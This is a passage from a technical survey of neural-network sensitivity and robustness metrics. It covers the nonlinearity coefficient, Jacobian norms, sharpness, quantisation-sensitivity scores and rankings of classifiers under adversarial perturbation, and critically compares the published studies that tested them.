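| Frobenius norm / √d | 1.581 | 0.0062 | 0.791 | 15.81 | 1.581 | 1.581 |
| Relative condition number | 1.265 | 1.265 | 1.265 | 1.265 | 0.020 | 128 |
| Relative noise sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.0005 | 20,402 |
| Fisher trace | 0.983 | 0.000015 | 0.492 | 0.023 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Normalised sensitivity χ | 1.211 | 1.211 | 0.856 | 1.211 | 1.211 | 1.211 |
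| NLC | 1.211 | 1.211 | 1.211 | 1.211 | 1.211 | 1.211 |

The NLC is the only metric that stays the same under all five changes. It is also unaffected by any invertible linear transformation of the inputs, so each input column can have its own units. For the outputs, only a common scaling, a rotation and a constant offset cancel. If one output is in grams and another in tonnes, the one in grams will dominate both traces unless the user standardises the outputs.

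### The case against raw gradients

Philipp and Carbonell argue that gradient sizes and Jacobian norms are unreliable because harmless changes can make them arbitrarily large or small. They mainly criticise the RMS derivative of the loss with respect to a single input, a common test for exploding or vanishing gradients. In a network that begins with a linear layer and batch normalisation, multiplying the data by a constant changes neither the outputs nor the course of training, but it divides this derivative by the constant. Doubling the loss, for example by using squared error instead of half the squared error (both are in use), doubles the derivative, and halving the learning rate then restores the original training.

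In another of their examples, each input component appears c times, as it might in a higher-resolution image. They divide the scale of the first layer's initial weights by √c and its learning rate by c, which keeps training approximately the same. The NLC doesn't change, but the RMS derivative falls by a factor of √c. The norm of the whole gradient stays about the same because each copy gets its own random weights. This objection therefore applies to metrics that divide by √d, and much less to the norm itself.

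Their sawtooth example shows the opposite failure, where the function changes drastically but the gradient does not. A zigzag activation function with slopes of 1 and −1 has the same squared slope whatever its period. With a period of P, its output covers a range of P/2. If P is small compared with the spread of the input, the output is uniformly distributed over that range, with a variance of P²/48. For a standard normal input, the NLC is therefore about 6.9/P, or 6.9 for a period of 1 and 69 for a period of 0.1. Input noise of 0.01 moves the output by about 0.01 in both cases, but this is 7 per cent of the output's standard deviation in the first and 69 per cent in the second.

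In deep ReLU networks without batch normalisation, He initialisation, a popular way of choosing the initial weights, keeps the gradient stable as depth increases. But the outputs for different inputs become more alike, so the same gradient is larger relative to the differences between them.

These examples prove that a raw norm can mislead when networks differ in units, output scale or architecture, but it won't necessarily mislead in a study where all the networks use the same data format and loss. Philipp and Carbonell say that most of the metrics they criticise would have had significant predictive value in their own experiments.

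### Dependence on the data

The NLC describes a network together with a dataset. If the inputs to the running example all lie close to (1, 1), no ReLU ever switches and the NLC is 1 instead of 1.211. The difference can be much larger. Consider the function

f(x) = ReLU(10x + 0.5) − ReLU(10x − 0.5),

which is 0 below −0.05, 1 above 0.05 and has a slope of 10 in between. For standard normal inputs its NLC is 4.05. If half the inputs are −1 and half are 1, the slope is zero at every data point and so is the NLC, although the function is far from linear. Classifiers may come close to this case, since training tends to flatten a network around its training images.

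Philipp says the NLC is robust to changes in the data distribution. This is plausible for wide untrained networks, where each neuron sums so many inputs that the result is roughly normal for most datasets. It is less plausible for trained networks.

A test of whether a metric is robust to the data also has to cover the right range of inputs. *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025) reports that its own nonlinearity measure, JNE, hardly changed between uniform and normal inputs or between ranges of ±100, ±1,000 and ±10,000. The experiment used ReLU, Leaky ReLU, GELU and Swish. ReLU and Leaky ReLU have the same shape at every scale, and GELU and Swish are almost identical to ReLU for inputs in the hundreds. The results would probably have varied more around ±1, where GELU and Swish bend gradually.

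### What normalisation discards

Every linear function has an NLC of 1, including some that are easy to attack, such as the sum of 10,000 pixels. If the pixels are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.3, the sum has a standard deviation of 30. Adding 0.01 to every pixel increases the sum by 100, which is more than three standard deviations. The NLC does not measure this worst case because it averages over typical directions in the data.

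It also discards the output's offset, which can matter for training. Philipp and Carbonell found that networks whose RMS output before training was more than 1,000 times its spread over the data all had high test error after training, even if their NLC was low. They therefore report this ratio, the output bias, as a separate metric.

Adding the same rapidly varying function of the input to every logit would raise the NLC of the logits without changing any probability. Subtracting the mean logit at each input before computing the NLC prevents this.

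### When an absolute value is the right one

When the size of a disturbance is known in physical units, dividing by the spread of the data can hide the resulting output error. Suppose two linear networks estimate the pressure in a tank from a thermometer with a standard error of 0.5 °C, and both outputs rise by 2 kPa per degree. The temperature has a standard deviation of 10 °C in one network's data and 1 °C in the other's. Both networks have an NLC of 1 because they are linear. An engineer whose safety limit is in kilopascals instead needs the raw derivative multiplied by the thermometer's standard error, which gives an error of about 1 kPa for both pressure estimates.

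An engineer who wants to know whether the estimate still tracks real changes in pressure needs to compare the error with the normal variation in pressure. The error is 5 per cent of that variation at the first plant and 50 per cent at the second. Multiplying Labatie's χ by the noise-to-signal ratio of the input gives these percentages, but χ alone is 1 for both plants.

The same caution applies to noise levels that are already relative. If a noise test expresses its levels in standard deviations of the input, a level of 0.1 means an error of 1 °C at the first plant and 0.1 °C at the second. The thermometer's actual error corresponds to a level of 0.05 at the first plant and 0.5 at the second, so its effect has to be read at those levels.

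## Testing a metric against what it should predict

Normalisation makes a metric's values comparable across networks, but the values may still predict nothing useful. To test a metric, one measures it and an outcome on many networks and checks how well the metric predicts the outcome. Most of the evidence concerns performance on unseen data and the damage from storing weights at low precision.

### Setting up the test

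A test of a metric has to start with the outcome it should predict, because a metric can predict one measure of performance and fail to predict another. A network with 40 per cent error on its training data and 42 per cent on its test data has a generalisation gap of only two percentage points, yet it is a poor classifier. Test loss can also rise while test error stays the same. If the input (1, 1) of the running example belongs to the second class, the network misclassifies it with a cross-entropy loss of 1.31. Multiplying the logits by ten leaves the error unchanged but raises the loss to 10.

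The networks used to test a metric should differ in the same ways as the options the user is choosing between. A user choosing an architecture needs a test across architectures, while one choosing among training runs of a single architecture needs a test across runs that differ in settings such as the learning rate.

Kendall's tau is a common measure of agreement. It compares every pair of networks. A pair is concordant if the network with the higher metric also has the higher error, and discordant if it has the lower error. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among M networks, and no ties,

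τ = (C − D) / (M(M − 1)/2).

Tau depends only on the order of the values, so taking logarithms or changing units has no effect on it. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and a few extreme networks can dominate it.

If the metric and the error are unrelated, tau still varies around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of √(2(2M + 5)/(9M(M − 1))) for M networks. This is 0.25 for ten networks and 0.10 for 50, so a tau of 0.4 from ten networks is weak evidence. Plotting the data before calculating anything also helps, because tau can be close to zero despite a strong relationship if the error is lowest at a middle value of the metric and rises on both sides.

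Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about sharpness that apply to any metric. The strong hypothesis is that the metric correlates highly with generalisation. The weak hypothesis is that the networks with the lowest values generalise well, though others may too. A metric that satisfies only the weak hypothesis can still help someone pick a network that generalises well.

### Controlling for width, learning rate and training loss

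Width, learning rate and training loss can each affect both the metric and the outcome, which creates a correlation even if the metric itself is irrelevant. Suppose the tau between a metric and test error is 0.5, and both have a tau of −0.7 with width because the wider networks are less sensitive and more accurate. Kendall's partial tau removes the part that width accounts for:

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.02.

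Almost nothing is left. A simpler check is to rank the networks by width alone and see whether the metric does any better.

A confounder can also hide a relationship. Suppose three networks trained without data augmentation (extra training images made by shifting or flipping the originals) have sharpness values of 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 7, 8 and 9 per cent. Three others trained with augmentation have sharpness values of 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 4, 5 and 6 per cent. Tau is 1 within each group, but all nine pairs with one network from each group are discordant, so the pooled tau is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. The within-group tau is relevant to someone who has already decided whether to use augmentation, while the pooled tau is relevant to someone who hasn't.

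Studies usually control for training loss by setting a cut-off. Novak and colleagues kept only networks that classified all their training images correctly, with a few exceptions. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 1 per cent training error in their controlled experiment. The conclusions then apply only to networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, which many networks trained on ImageNet do not.

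Researchers can handle the learning rate either by comparing only networks trained at the same rate or by searching for the best rate for each architecture, as Philipp and Carbonell did. Searching tests whether the metric predicts the best result an architecture can reach.

Averaging tau over many groups can hide groups in which the metric fails, so it is worth reporting the worst group as well as the average. Dziugaite and colleagues criticised an influential protocol by Jiang and colleagues on similar grounds in 2020. Forouzesh and colleagues mention the example of module criticality, a measure based on how far the weights have moved from their initial values. It correlates positively with generalisation across architectures, but negatively across widths of the same architecture.

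### The Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap

In 2018 Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They chose the width, depth, activation function, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and initial weight scale at random. Widths ranged from 1 to 65,536 neurons and depths from 2 to 65 layers.

The main CIFAR-10 analysis by Novak and colleagues covered 2,160 networks with 100 per cent training accuracy. The Jacobian norm of the probabilities rose with the generalisation gap, but the number of transitions between linear regions generally did not. The pattern was the same for 2,097 networks on CIFAR-100. Novak and colleagues plot these relationships without giving a correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relationships is hard to compare with later results.

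The Jacobian norm predicted the gap better than training loss or parameter count. Training loss did not correlate well with the gap. Having fewer parameters did not help either, since the best network had about 10,000 times as many as the smallest one able to fit the data. All the networks received inputs with the same normalisation, so differences in input units can't explain the result.

Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting. They varied whether the labels were correct or random, whether training used data augmentation, whether the activation function was a ReLU or one that levels off, and whether each training step used a small batch or the whole dataset. In every comparison, the setting with the smaller gap tended to have the lower Jacobian norm. It also tended to have the lower transition count, except in the comparison of batch sizes.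 Transition counts therefore tracked the gap much better when width and depth were fixed than across networks of different sizes.

The norm was less reliable for individual images. Test images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified ones.

### Noise sensitivity and test loss

In 2020 Forouzesh and colleagues tested their noise sensitivity S, computed on the logits, across several families of convolutional networks. On logarithmic scales, the Pearson correlation between S and test loss was 0.97. They trained the networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images because reaching zero training loss on the full dataset would have taken too much computation.

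They also give a theoretical reason to expect a relationship. If the training loss is close to zero, most of the test loss should come from variance, meaning that networks trained from different random starts disagree about unseen inputs. The logits of a ReLU network without biases equal Jx, where J is the Jacobian at x. With random weights, the variance of the logits therefore depends on J in the same way as the response to input noise does. If the inputs have a mean square of σ_x² per coordinate and the noise has variance σ², this gives

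test loss ≈ √( ½ × (K − 1)/K × S σ_x²/σ² ),

where K is the number of classes. The loss should double when S quadruples.

The derivation treats the weights as independent random numbers. It also replaces the cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit, with a quantity that can't exceed 1. The scale of the logits may explain part of the correlation more simply. Forouzesh and colleagues note that dividing the logits by a constant divides the test loss by roughly that constant and S by its square. Networks that differ only in the scale of their logits would therefore follow much the same curve, even though they make the same predictions.

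An experiment on a subset of MNIST supports this concern. Forouzesh and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by a constant chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy. The table gives Pearson correlations for four-layer networks before and after scaling.

| Quantities compared | Before temperature scaling | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss and S | 0.958 | 0.841 |
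| Test loss and test error | −0.797 | 0.137 |
| S and test error | −0.757 | 0.087 |

Before scaling, the more sensitive networks had higher losses but lower error rates. After scaling, S still correlated with the loss but had almost no relation to the error rate, so it would have been a poor basis for choosing the most accurate of these networks.

The correlations were also weaker among larger networks. For VGG13, VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet34, with test accuracies of up to 87 per cent, the correlation with test loss was 0.648 for S, 0.414 for the Jacobian norm of the logits and 0.116 for the Jacobian norm of the probabilities. Novak and colleagues had found the norm of the probabilities more predictive than that of the logits, but they studied fully connected networks and predicted the gap in accuracy, whereas Forouzesh and colleagues studied convolutional networks and predicted test loss.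 Both results can be correct, because softmax makes the Jacobian of the probabilities small wherever a network is confident, even where it is wrong.

Forouzesh and colleagues found that S measured before training also predicted the final test loss, provided that the initial weights came from a standard normal distribution and training used no dropout, batch normalisation or max-pooling. For a fully connected network under these conditions, their formula for S depends only on width and depth once the task and the noise are fixed, so the correlation shows only that width and depth predict the loss. The usual He and Xavier initialisations give networks of different widths the same initial sensitivity, so S measured before training cannot predict how their losses differ.

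### The nonlinearity coefficient before training

Philipp and Carbonell drew 250 random fully connected architectures for each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and waveform-noise, a smaller benchmark. They measured the NLC of all 750 architectures before training, then trained each one with 40 different starting learning rates and kept the run with the lowest validation error. The whole study took 55,000 training runs.

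On all three datasets, the lowest test errors occurred at an initial NLC between about 1 and 3, and the best achievable error rose as the NLC moved away from this range. Some architectures inside the range still did badly, partly because of the high output bias described earlier. A very high NLC is therefore a good reason to reject a fully connected architecture, but a value between 1 and 3 doesn't guarantee low test error.

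Several high-NLC architectures reached zero or almost zero training error on waveform-noise, although one needed a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. High-NLC architectures therefore didn't fail simply because they were impossible to train. When Philipp and Carbonell added small random perturbations to the test inputs, the error of most high-NLC networks rose at extremely low noise levels. Replacing the original optimiser with Adam gave closely matching results on waveform-noise.

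Depth remains a possible confounder. The deeper architectures in the CIFAR-10 sample tended to have higher test errors, which Philipp and Carbonell attribute mainly to their higher NLC. Depth could instead increase test error in some other way and raise the NLC as a side effect. Comparing architectures of equal depth would help separate these explanations. Skip connections also influenced test error, since networks that had them made fewer errors than others with the same NLC.

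The NLC after training correlated less strongly with test error than the NLC before training. The study used one random initialisation per architecture and no convolutional networks, so the range from 1 to 3 is only a starting point for other kinds of network.

### Sharpness and the learning rate

Earlier studies on small image datasets had found that flatter networks generalise better. In 2023 Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether this also holds for modern networks, mainly using worst-case adaptive sharpness. In the table, "normalisation" means the rescaling of the logits described earlier.

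| Networks | Relation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | No useful prediction on ImageNet; negative on unusual images such as sketches |
| 50 versions of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned with different random seeds | Tau of at most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Strong within groups with the same augmentation; 0.30 or −0.36 when pooled, depending on normalisation |
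| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | No strong positive relation within groups; −0.68 without normalisation |

The BERT experiment is a particularly clean test because only the random seed varied. On one set of unusual sentences, the test error ranged from about 45 to 95 per cent, so there was plenty of variation to predict. With 50 networks, a tau of 0.04 could easily arise by chance.

For the CIFAR-10 experiments, they trained 200 networks of each type and kept those with at most 1 per cent training error. They tried 12 definitions of sharpness at several perturbation sizes, and none supported either the strong or the weak hypothesis.

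The learning rate explains much of the pattern. Networks trained with higher learning rates tended to be flatter. A higher rate often improves generalisation in a ResNet trained from random weights, so flatness looks beneficial there. But when training starts from well-trained weights, as with CLIP, a high rate damages features learned from a much larger dataset, and the flatter networks do worse on unusual images. Batch size, momentum and weight decay affect training noise in much the same way as the learning rate, so a study that varies all of them may be testing a single factor.

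Andriushchenko and colleagues also show that the best definition of sharpness depends on the data. They use a linear model whose coefficients βᵢ are products of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. Models with coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have sums of 2 and 4 but largest coefficients of 2 and 1, so the two definitions rank them in opposite orders. The sum is a good guide when only a few inputs matter, and the maximum is better when all matter about equally. In a test with 200 such models, where 90 per cent of the true coefficients were zero, the sum reached a tau of about 0.8.

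More recent work also suggests that results depend on which networks are compared. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with various settings and found low correlations between the generalisation gap and measures based on weight norms or margins. It proposes counting the regions that the decision boundary divides the input space into. The predicted class is the same throughout each region, so there are usually far fewer of these regions than linear regions.

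*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) combines sharpness with either a norm of the function the network computes or a norm of its parameters. When the study pooled networks across architectures, optimisers or datasets, the function norm kept its explanatory power, but that of the parameter norm could drop sharply. Results with the function norm also depended less on which definition of sharpness was used. This fits the earlier finding that metrics based on weights can vary between networks that compute the same function.

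### Damage from low-precision weights

Quantisation stores a network's weights, and often its activations, with fewer bits. Metrics that predict which layers can tolerate this are easier to test than metrics that predict generalisation, because one can quantise only one layer and measure the loss of accuracy directly.

Población-Criado, Garcia-Gasulla and Quinones (2026), in *RAMP*, tested 13 metrics this way on four image classifiers trained to detect synthetic images. They quantised one layer at a time to eight bits. Their main score is recall, the share of the layers most damaged by quantisation that the metric also ranks at the top. They averaged it over the top 10, 20 and 30 per cent of layers. A random ranking would score about 0.2.

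They then used three of the metrics to choose which layers to quantise together, and ran the resulting networks on two processors. They counted an accuracy loss of more than 15 percentage points as a collapse.

| Metric | Average recall | Collapses in eight deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of the output probabilities | 0.766 | 0 |
| KL divergence of the output probabilities | 0.766 | Not deployed |
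| Cosine dissimilarity of the logits | 0.726 | Not deployed |
| Mean squared change in the logits | 0.704 | Not deployed |
| Score based on the Hessian trace (HAWQ-V2) | 0.509 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of the weights | 0.496 | 2 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio of the layer | 0.045 | Not deployed |
| Number of parameters | 0.031 | Not deployed |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, and unlike the KL divergence it is symmetric and bounded. Metrics based on the network's output clearly did best. However, Población-Criado and colleagues warn that these metrics are "favoured by construction" in a correlation with accuracy, since the metrics and accuracy are computed from the same logits. The recall scores have the same bias. Output-based metrics also require running the network once for every quantised layer, which is most of the computation needed to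 measure the accuracy loss directly. But unlike accuracy, they need no labels and detect changes too small to alter a prediction.

The lowest scores in the table are far below chance, so those metrics ranked the layers almost backwards. For the signal-to-noise ratio, the cause may simply be the direction of the ranking. A high ratio normally means little damage, so ranking the layers from lowest to highest ratio might have scored much higher.

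The eight successful deployments support the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but less strongly than their number suggests, because they involved only four networks, each run on two processors with similar accuracy. Recall also did not fully predict the number of collapses. The Hessian score had slightly higher recall than the standard deviation but twice as many collapses. The quantised networks also ran at different speeds. On one processor, EfficientNet-B0 kept 96.6 per cent accuracy at 8.6 milliseconds per image when the standard deviation guided quantisation, and 95.1 per cent at 7.0 milliseconds when the Jensen–Shannon divergence did. A fairer comparison would set the same time or memory limit for every metric.

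### KL divergence against the signal-to-noise ratio

*A KL Lens on Quantization* (Kong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on six language models. Four are Mamba models, which carry a running state from one token to the next and so are not strictly feedforward. The other two, Hymba and Zamba, combine this design with transformer layers. The outcome to be predicted was the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token) after quantising one layer to eight bits. The table gives Kendall's tau between this rise and two metrics. The signal-to-noise ratio here compares the size of the original logits with the size of the change in them after quantisation.

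| Model | KL divergence | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Mamba-380M | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Mamba2-130M | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Hymba | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Zamba | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The text of the paper gives the averages as 0.79 and 0.76. The 0.76 matches the average without Mamba2-130M, so it may come from an earlier version of the table. The KL divergence did better on all four Mamba models, and the signal-to-noise ratio did better on both hybrids. Kong and colleagues report that the difference is highly significant (p < 10⁻⁶), but a paired, one-sided t-test on the six pairs of values in the table gives a p-value of about 0.1.

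There is a good theoretical reason to prefer the KL divergence. A common shift in all the logits doesn't affect the perplexity, but it can make the signal-to-noise ratio arbitrarily low. If p is the original distribution, q the quantised one and the text follows p, then

perplexity of q = perplexity of p × exp(KL(p‖q)).

Other results in the paper are harder to explain. The KL divergence isn't symmetric, and Kong and colleagues describe the version with a tau of 0.79 as penalising probability that q gives to tokens unlikely under p. That fits KL(q‖p), but their formula supports KL(p‖q). The other direction had an average tau of −0.13, although the two are nearly equal for small changes and so should rank most layers alike at eight bits. The change in cross-entropy had an average tau of −0.06, although it must rank layers exactly as the change in perplexity does on the same text.

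The printed algorithm also misapplies Kendall's tau. It sorts the layers by each quantity and compares the two sorted lists of layer numbers, but tau should compare the layers' scores or ranks, listed in the same layer order. Suppose the true order of damage is layer 2, layer 1, layer 3, and the metric's order is layer 2, layer 3, layer 1. The orders agree on two of the three pairs of layers, so tau is 1/3, but applying the formula to the lists (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1) gives −1. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the coefficients in the table may be wrong.

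The practical results are more convincing. Mamba-130M had a perplexity of 21.59 at 16 bits and 25.32 with uniform eight-bit storage, which took 126 megabytes. When Kong and colleagues used the KL scores to give sensitive layers more bits, perplexity fell to 21.61 at 136 megabytes, so the scores identified the layers that needed the extra bits. They compared this only with uniform precision, which doesn't show that the signal-to-noise ratio would have done worse.

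### When the other layers are already quantised

Quantising one layer at a time measures each layer's sensitivity with the other layers at full precision. In the final network most other layers are quantised too, which can change that sensitivity. The two-weight loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² from the discussion of sharpness is an example. At the minimum (1, 1), raising w₁ to 1.2 increases the loss from 0 to 0.04. If w₂ has already been rounded to 0.5, the same change lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.16.

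Derivatives taken at the full-precision weights can't predict this reversal. The gradient at (1, 1) is zero, and the second derivative predicts an increase of 0.04. At the rounded point (1, 0.5), the gradient with respect to w₁ is −0.5, which predicts a change of −0.1, close to the true change of −0.09.

Li, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleBITS*, found the same effect in Gemma2-9B, a language model with about nine billion weights. They stored all its layers with three bits per weight, restored one layer at a time to 16 bits and measured the change in loss. Neither the first-order metric nor the two second-order metrics computed at full precision ranked the layers correctly. A first-order metric computed at the quantised weights did, although it tended to overestimate the change in loss. It also ranked the layers correctly in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose most sensitive layers are in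 different places.

Li and colleagues then used each metric to choose 1 per cent of the individual weights to keep at 16 bits, and quantised the rest to three bits. First-order gradients computed at the quantised weights improved perplexity the most. In their full method, which changes the precision of small blocks step by step, recomputing the gradients after every step worked better than reusing those from the first step.

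*LAMPQ* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shift in DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. It measures the accuracy loss from quantising one layer at a time to one bit, first in the original network and then after quantising the first block to two bits. The pattern of sensitivities changed considerably, especially in blocks 4 to 8. A ranking made at full precision can therefore become outdated as soon as quantisation begins.

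Kim and colleagues also found that scores for different types of layer may not be comparable. An earlier metric for vision transformers gave values that differed by a factor of 10 to 40 between attention modules and the fully connected modules that follow them. Kim and colleagues instead use the trace of the Fisher matrix and rescale it for each layer type. They quantise a few layers of each type, measure the average accuracy loss, and divide it by the average trace. They then multiply every trace of that type by this ratio, which expresses all the scores as expected losses of accuracy. This takes far fewer direct measurements than testing every layer.

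### Correlation and cause

A correlation across networks shows that a metric can help predict the outcome for similar networks, but not that reducing the metric would improve the outcome. Forouzesh and colleagues give this caveat about their own results. A correlation is enough for choosing among trained networks, but deciding whether to add a sensitivity penalty to training requires evidence that reducing the metric improves the outcome.

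The rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used can make raw sharpness arbitrarily large without changing any prediction, so raw sharpness can't by itself cause test errors. The same is true of the Jacobian norm of the logits, because multiplying all the logits by ten makes the norm ten times larger without changing the predicted classes. These arguments don't apply to metrics that are invariant to such changes, and they don't rule out that some property related to the raw metric affects generalisation.

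Training with a penalty on the metric is a more practical experiment. Hoffman and colleagues tried this on MNIST, and the penalty cut the Jacobian norm about thirtyfold with little effect on test accuracy, although MNIST leaves little room for improvement. A clear gain on a harder dataset would be evidence that the penalty helps, but it would not prove that the lower norm was the reason, because a penalty also changes the weights, the margins and the course of training.

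Quantisation experiments give firmer causal evidence. If only one layer's precision changes, that change must cause any difference in accuracy on the same test data. The result may not hold if the other layers' precision is different, and the effects of several layers need not add up. In the two-weight example, rounding w₂ to 0.5 raises the loss by 0.25 and raising w₁ to 1.2 raises it by 0.04, but making both changes raises it by only 0.16.

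## Finding out why two metrics disagree

Robustness metrics often rank the same network in a group as most robust but order the others differently. One can usually find the reason by changing one choice at a time, such as the output or the perturbation size, and checking whether the two rankings then match.

### Studies that rank the same networks by several metrics

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers. It measured the average size of the changes that successful attacks needed, both by Euclidean length and by the largest change to any pixel value, and computed CLEVER scores. The broad pattern was the same for all three metrics. AlexNet, the oldest network, was the most robust. More accurate networks tended to be less robust, and networks from the same family had similar values.

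A fourth metric did not follow this pattern. It measured how often attacks succeeded when they had to raise the target class's logit at least 40 above every other logit. These attacks almost never succeeded against MobileNet-0.50-160, although the other metrics showed it to be one of the most vulnerable networks.

*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) ranks 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench. Its metric, also called GREAT Score, is computed without attacking the classifier. For each generated image, it takes the correct class's probability minus the highest wrong-class probability, sets negative differences to zero, and multiplies the result by √(π/2), about 1.25. The score is the average over images. The table gives Spearman's rho, which is Pearson's correlation between two lists of ranks.

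| Rankings compared | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack with perturbations of length 0.3 and of length 0.7, test images | 0.9485 |
| AutoAttack on test images and on generated images | 0.7296 |
| GREAT Score and AutoAttack on test images | 0.6618 |
| The same, after recalibrating the outputs | 0.8971 |
| GREAT Score and AutoAttack on generated images | 0.3690 |
| The same, after recalibrating the outputs | 0.6941 |

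In the running example, the formula gives a score of 0.58 at (1, 1), which is more than the exact adversarial distance of 0.447, although Li and colleagues present the score as a guaranteed lower bound on that distance. It is safer to treat the score as a measure of confidence.

Zhang and colleagues compared six metrics on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The metrics were the two averages of the Fisher eigenvalue, a local Lipschitz constant, a CLEVER-type gradient norm, and the success rates of the Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks. PGD takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the perturbation within a fixed size. The table ranks the networks from most robust (1) to least robust (4). The last column is a theoretical ranking based on upper bounds for each architecture.

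| Network | Lipschitz constant, gradient norm, mean eigenvalue | Carlini–Wagner success, mean reciprocal eigenvalue | PGD success | Architectural bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ViT-B-16 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet18 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DenseNet121 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

All six measured metrics rank VGG16 first, but they rank the other networks in three different orders. Perfect agreement between two metrics would be weak evidence that they are related, because two unrelated rankings of four networks have a 1 in 24 chance of matching.

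### Six tests

The table lists six possible causes of a disagreement and a test for each, in the order to try them. Each test changes one choice and keeps the others fixed.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Output | Divide each network's logits by its mean margin and recompute both metrics |
| Direction | Compare random, worst-case and realistic perturbations of equal length |
| Size | Recompute both metrics at several perturbation sizes |
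| Inputs and summary | Use the same inputs for both metrics, and compare the mean, median and maximum |
| Loose bounds | Find a lower and an upper bound for each network, and check whether the ranges overlap |
| Units and parameterisation | Convert both metrics to the same units, and rescale the weights without changing the function |

### Output

Multiplying the logits of the running example by ten leaves every predicted class unchanged, but it moves the metrics in different directions.

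| Metric at (1, 1) | Original | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian | 2.236 | 22.36 |
| Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian | 0.622 | 0.00144 |
| Fisher trace | 0.983 | 0.0227 |
| Adversarial distance | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| Relative condition number | 1.265 | 1.265 |

If these were two separate networks, the second would be ten times more sensitive by the logit norm but over 400 times less sensitive by the probability norm. Dividing each network's logits by its margin makes the two networks identical, so the whole disagreement comes from the output scale.

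An approximation by Zhang and colleagues explains the fall in the Fisher trace. For a confident network, the largest Fisher eigenvalue is about e^(−g)‖∇g‖², where g is the margin. Multiplying the logits by ten raises ‖∇g‖² from 5 to 500 but reduces e^(−g) to e^(−10), or 0.000045, so the product is only 0.0227. Multiplying the original logits by 1.5 instead raises the probability norm from 0.622 to 0.71, so the direction of the change depends on how confident the network already is.

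Output scale also explains the odd result for MobileNet-0.50-160. Su and colleagues point out that logit ranges differ between networks, so a gap of 40 is much harder to reach in some than in others.

The recalibration in the GREAT Score study changed only the final step, which converts logits to scores. The networks and their decisions stayed the same, yet the correlation with AutoAttack on test images rose from 0.66 to 0.90. Part of this rise may come from selection, because Li and colleagues tried four output functions and searched for the temperature that best matched the results of a Carlini–Wagner attack on the same 17 networks.

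In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove the effect of logit scale by dividing each margin by the largest drop that a permitted perturbation could cause, as estimated from the gradient. For Euclidean perturbations of length ε, this drop is ε‖∇g‖. In the running example, the normalised margin is 1/(ε√5) ≈ 0.447/ε, which is the adversarial distance divided by the permitted length. Multiplying the logits by ten changes neither the normalised margin nor the adversarial distance.

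### Direction

A linear classifier with two classes shows how much direction matters. Suppose it decides by the sign of wᵀx + b, and this sum equals m at the input. The sum changes fastest along w, so the shortest change that alters the prediction has length r = |m|/‖w‖. A random step of length t is spread over all d inputs, so its RMS effect on the sum is only t‖w‖/√d. It therefore needs a length of about

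t ≈ |m| / (‖w‖/√d) = √d r.

For CIFAR-10 images, this is the factor of 55 found earlier for a Jacobian of rank one. The factor varies widely between directions. If steps may go forwards or backwards, its median is 82, and 90 per cent of directions require a step between 28 and 880 times the worst-case length.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this result to nonlinear classifiers. They also studied noise between random and worst-case, where an attacker chooses the best perturbation within a random subspace of dimension k. The required length is then about √(d/k) times the adversarial distance. If k is 1 per cent of d, the factor is only 10, so mostly random noise can still be dangerous if an attacker controls a small part of it.

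Their theorem requires the decision boundary to be nearly flat. At each point on the boundary, they find the largest ball that touches it from one side without crossing it. They define the curvature as one divided by the smallest radius among these balls. The product of curvature and adversarial distance must be below 0.2k/(ζd), where ζ is close to 1 for large k but very large for a single direction (k = 1). Even for linear classifiers, the theorem's limits for a single direction are far apart, running from 0.25√d to 363√d with ten classes and 90 per cent confidence.

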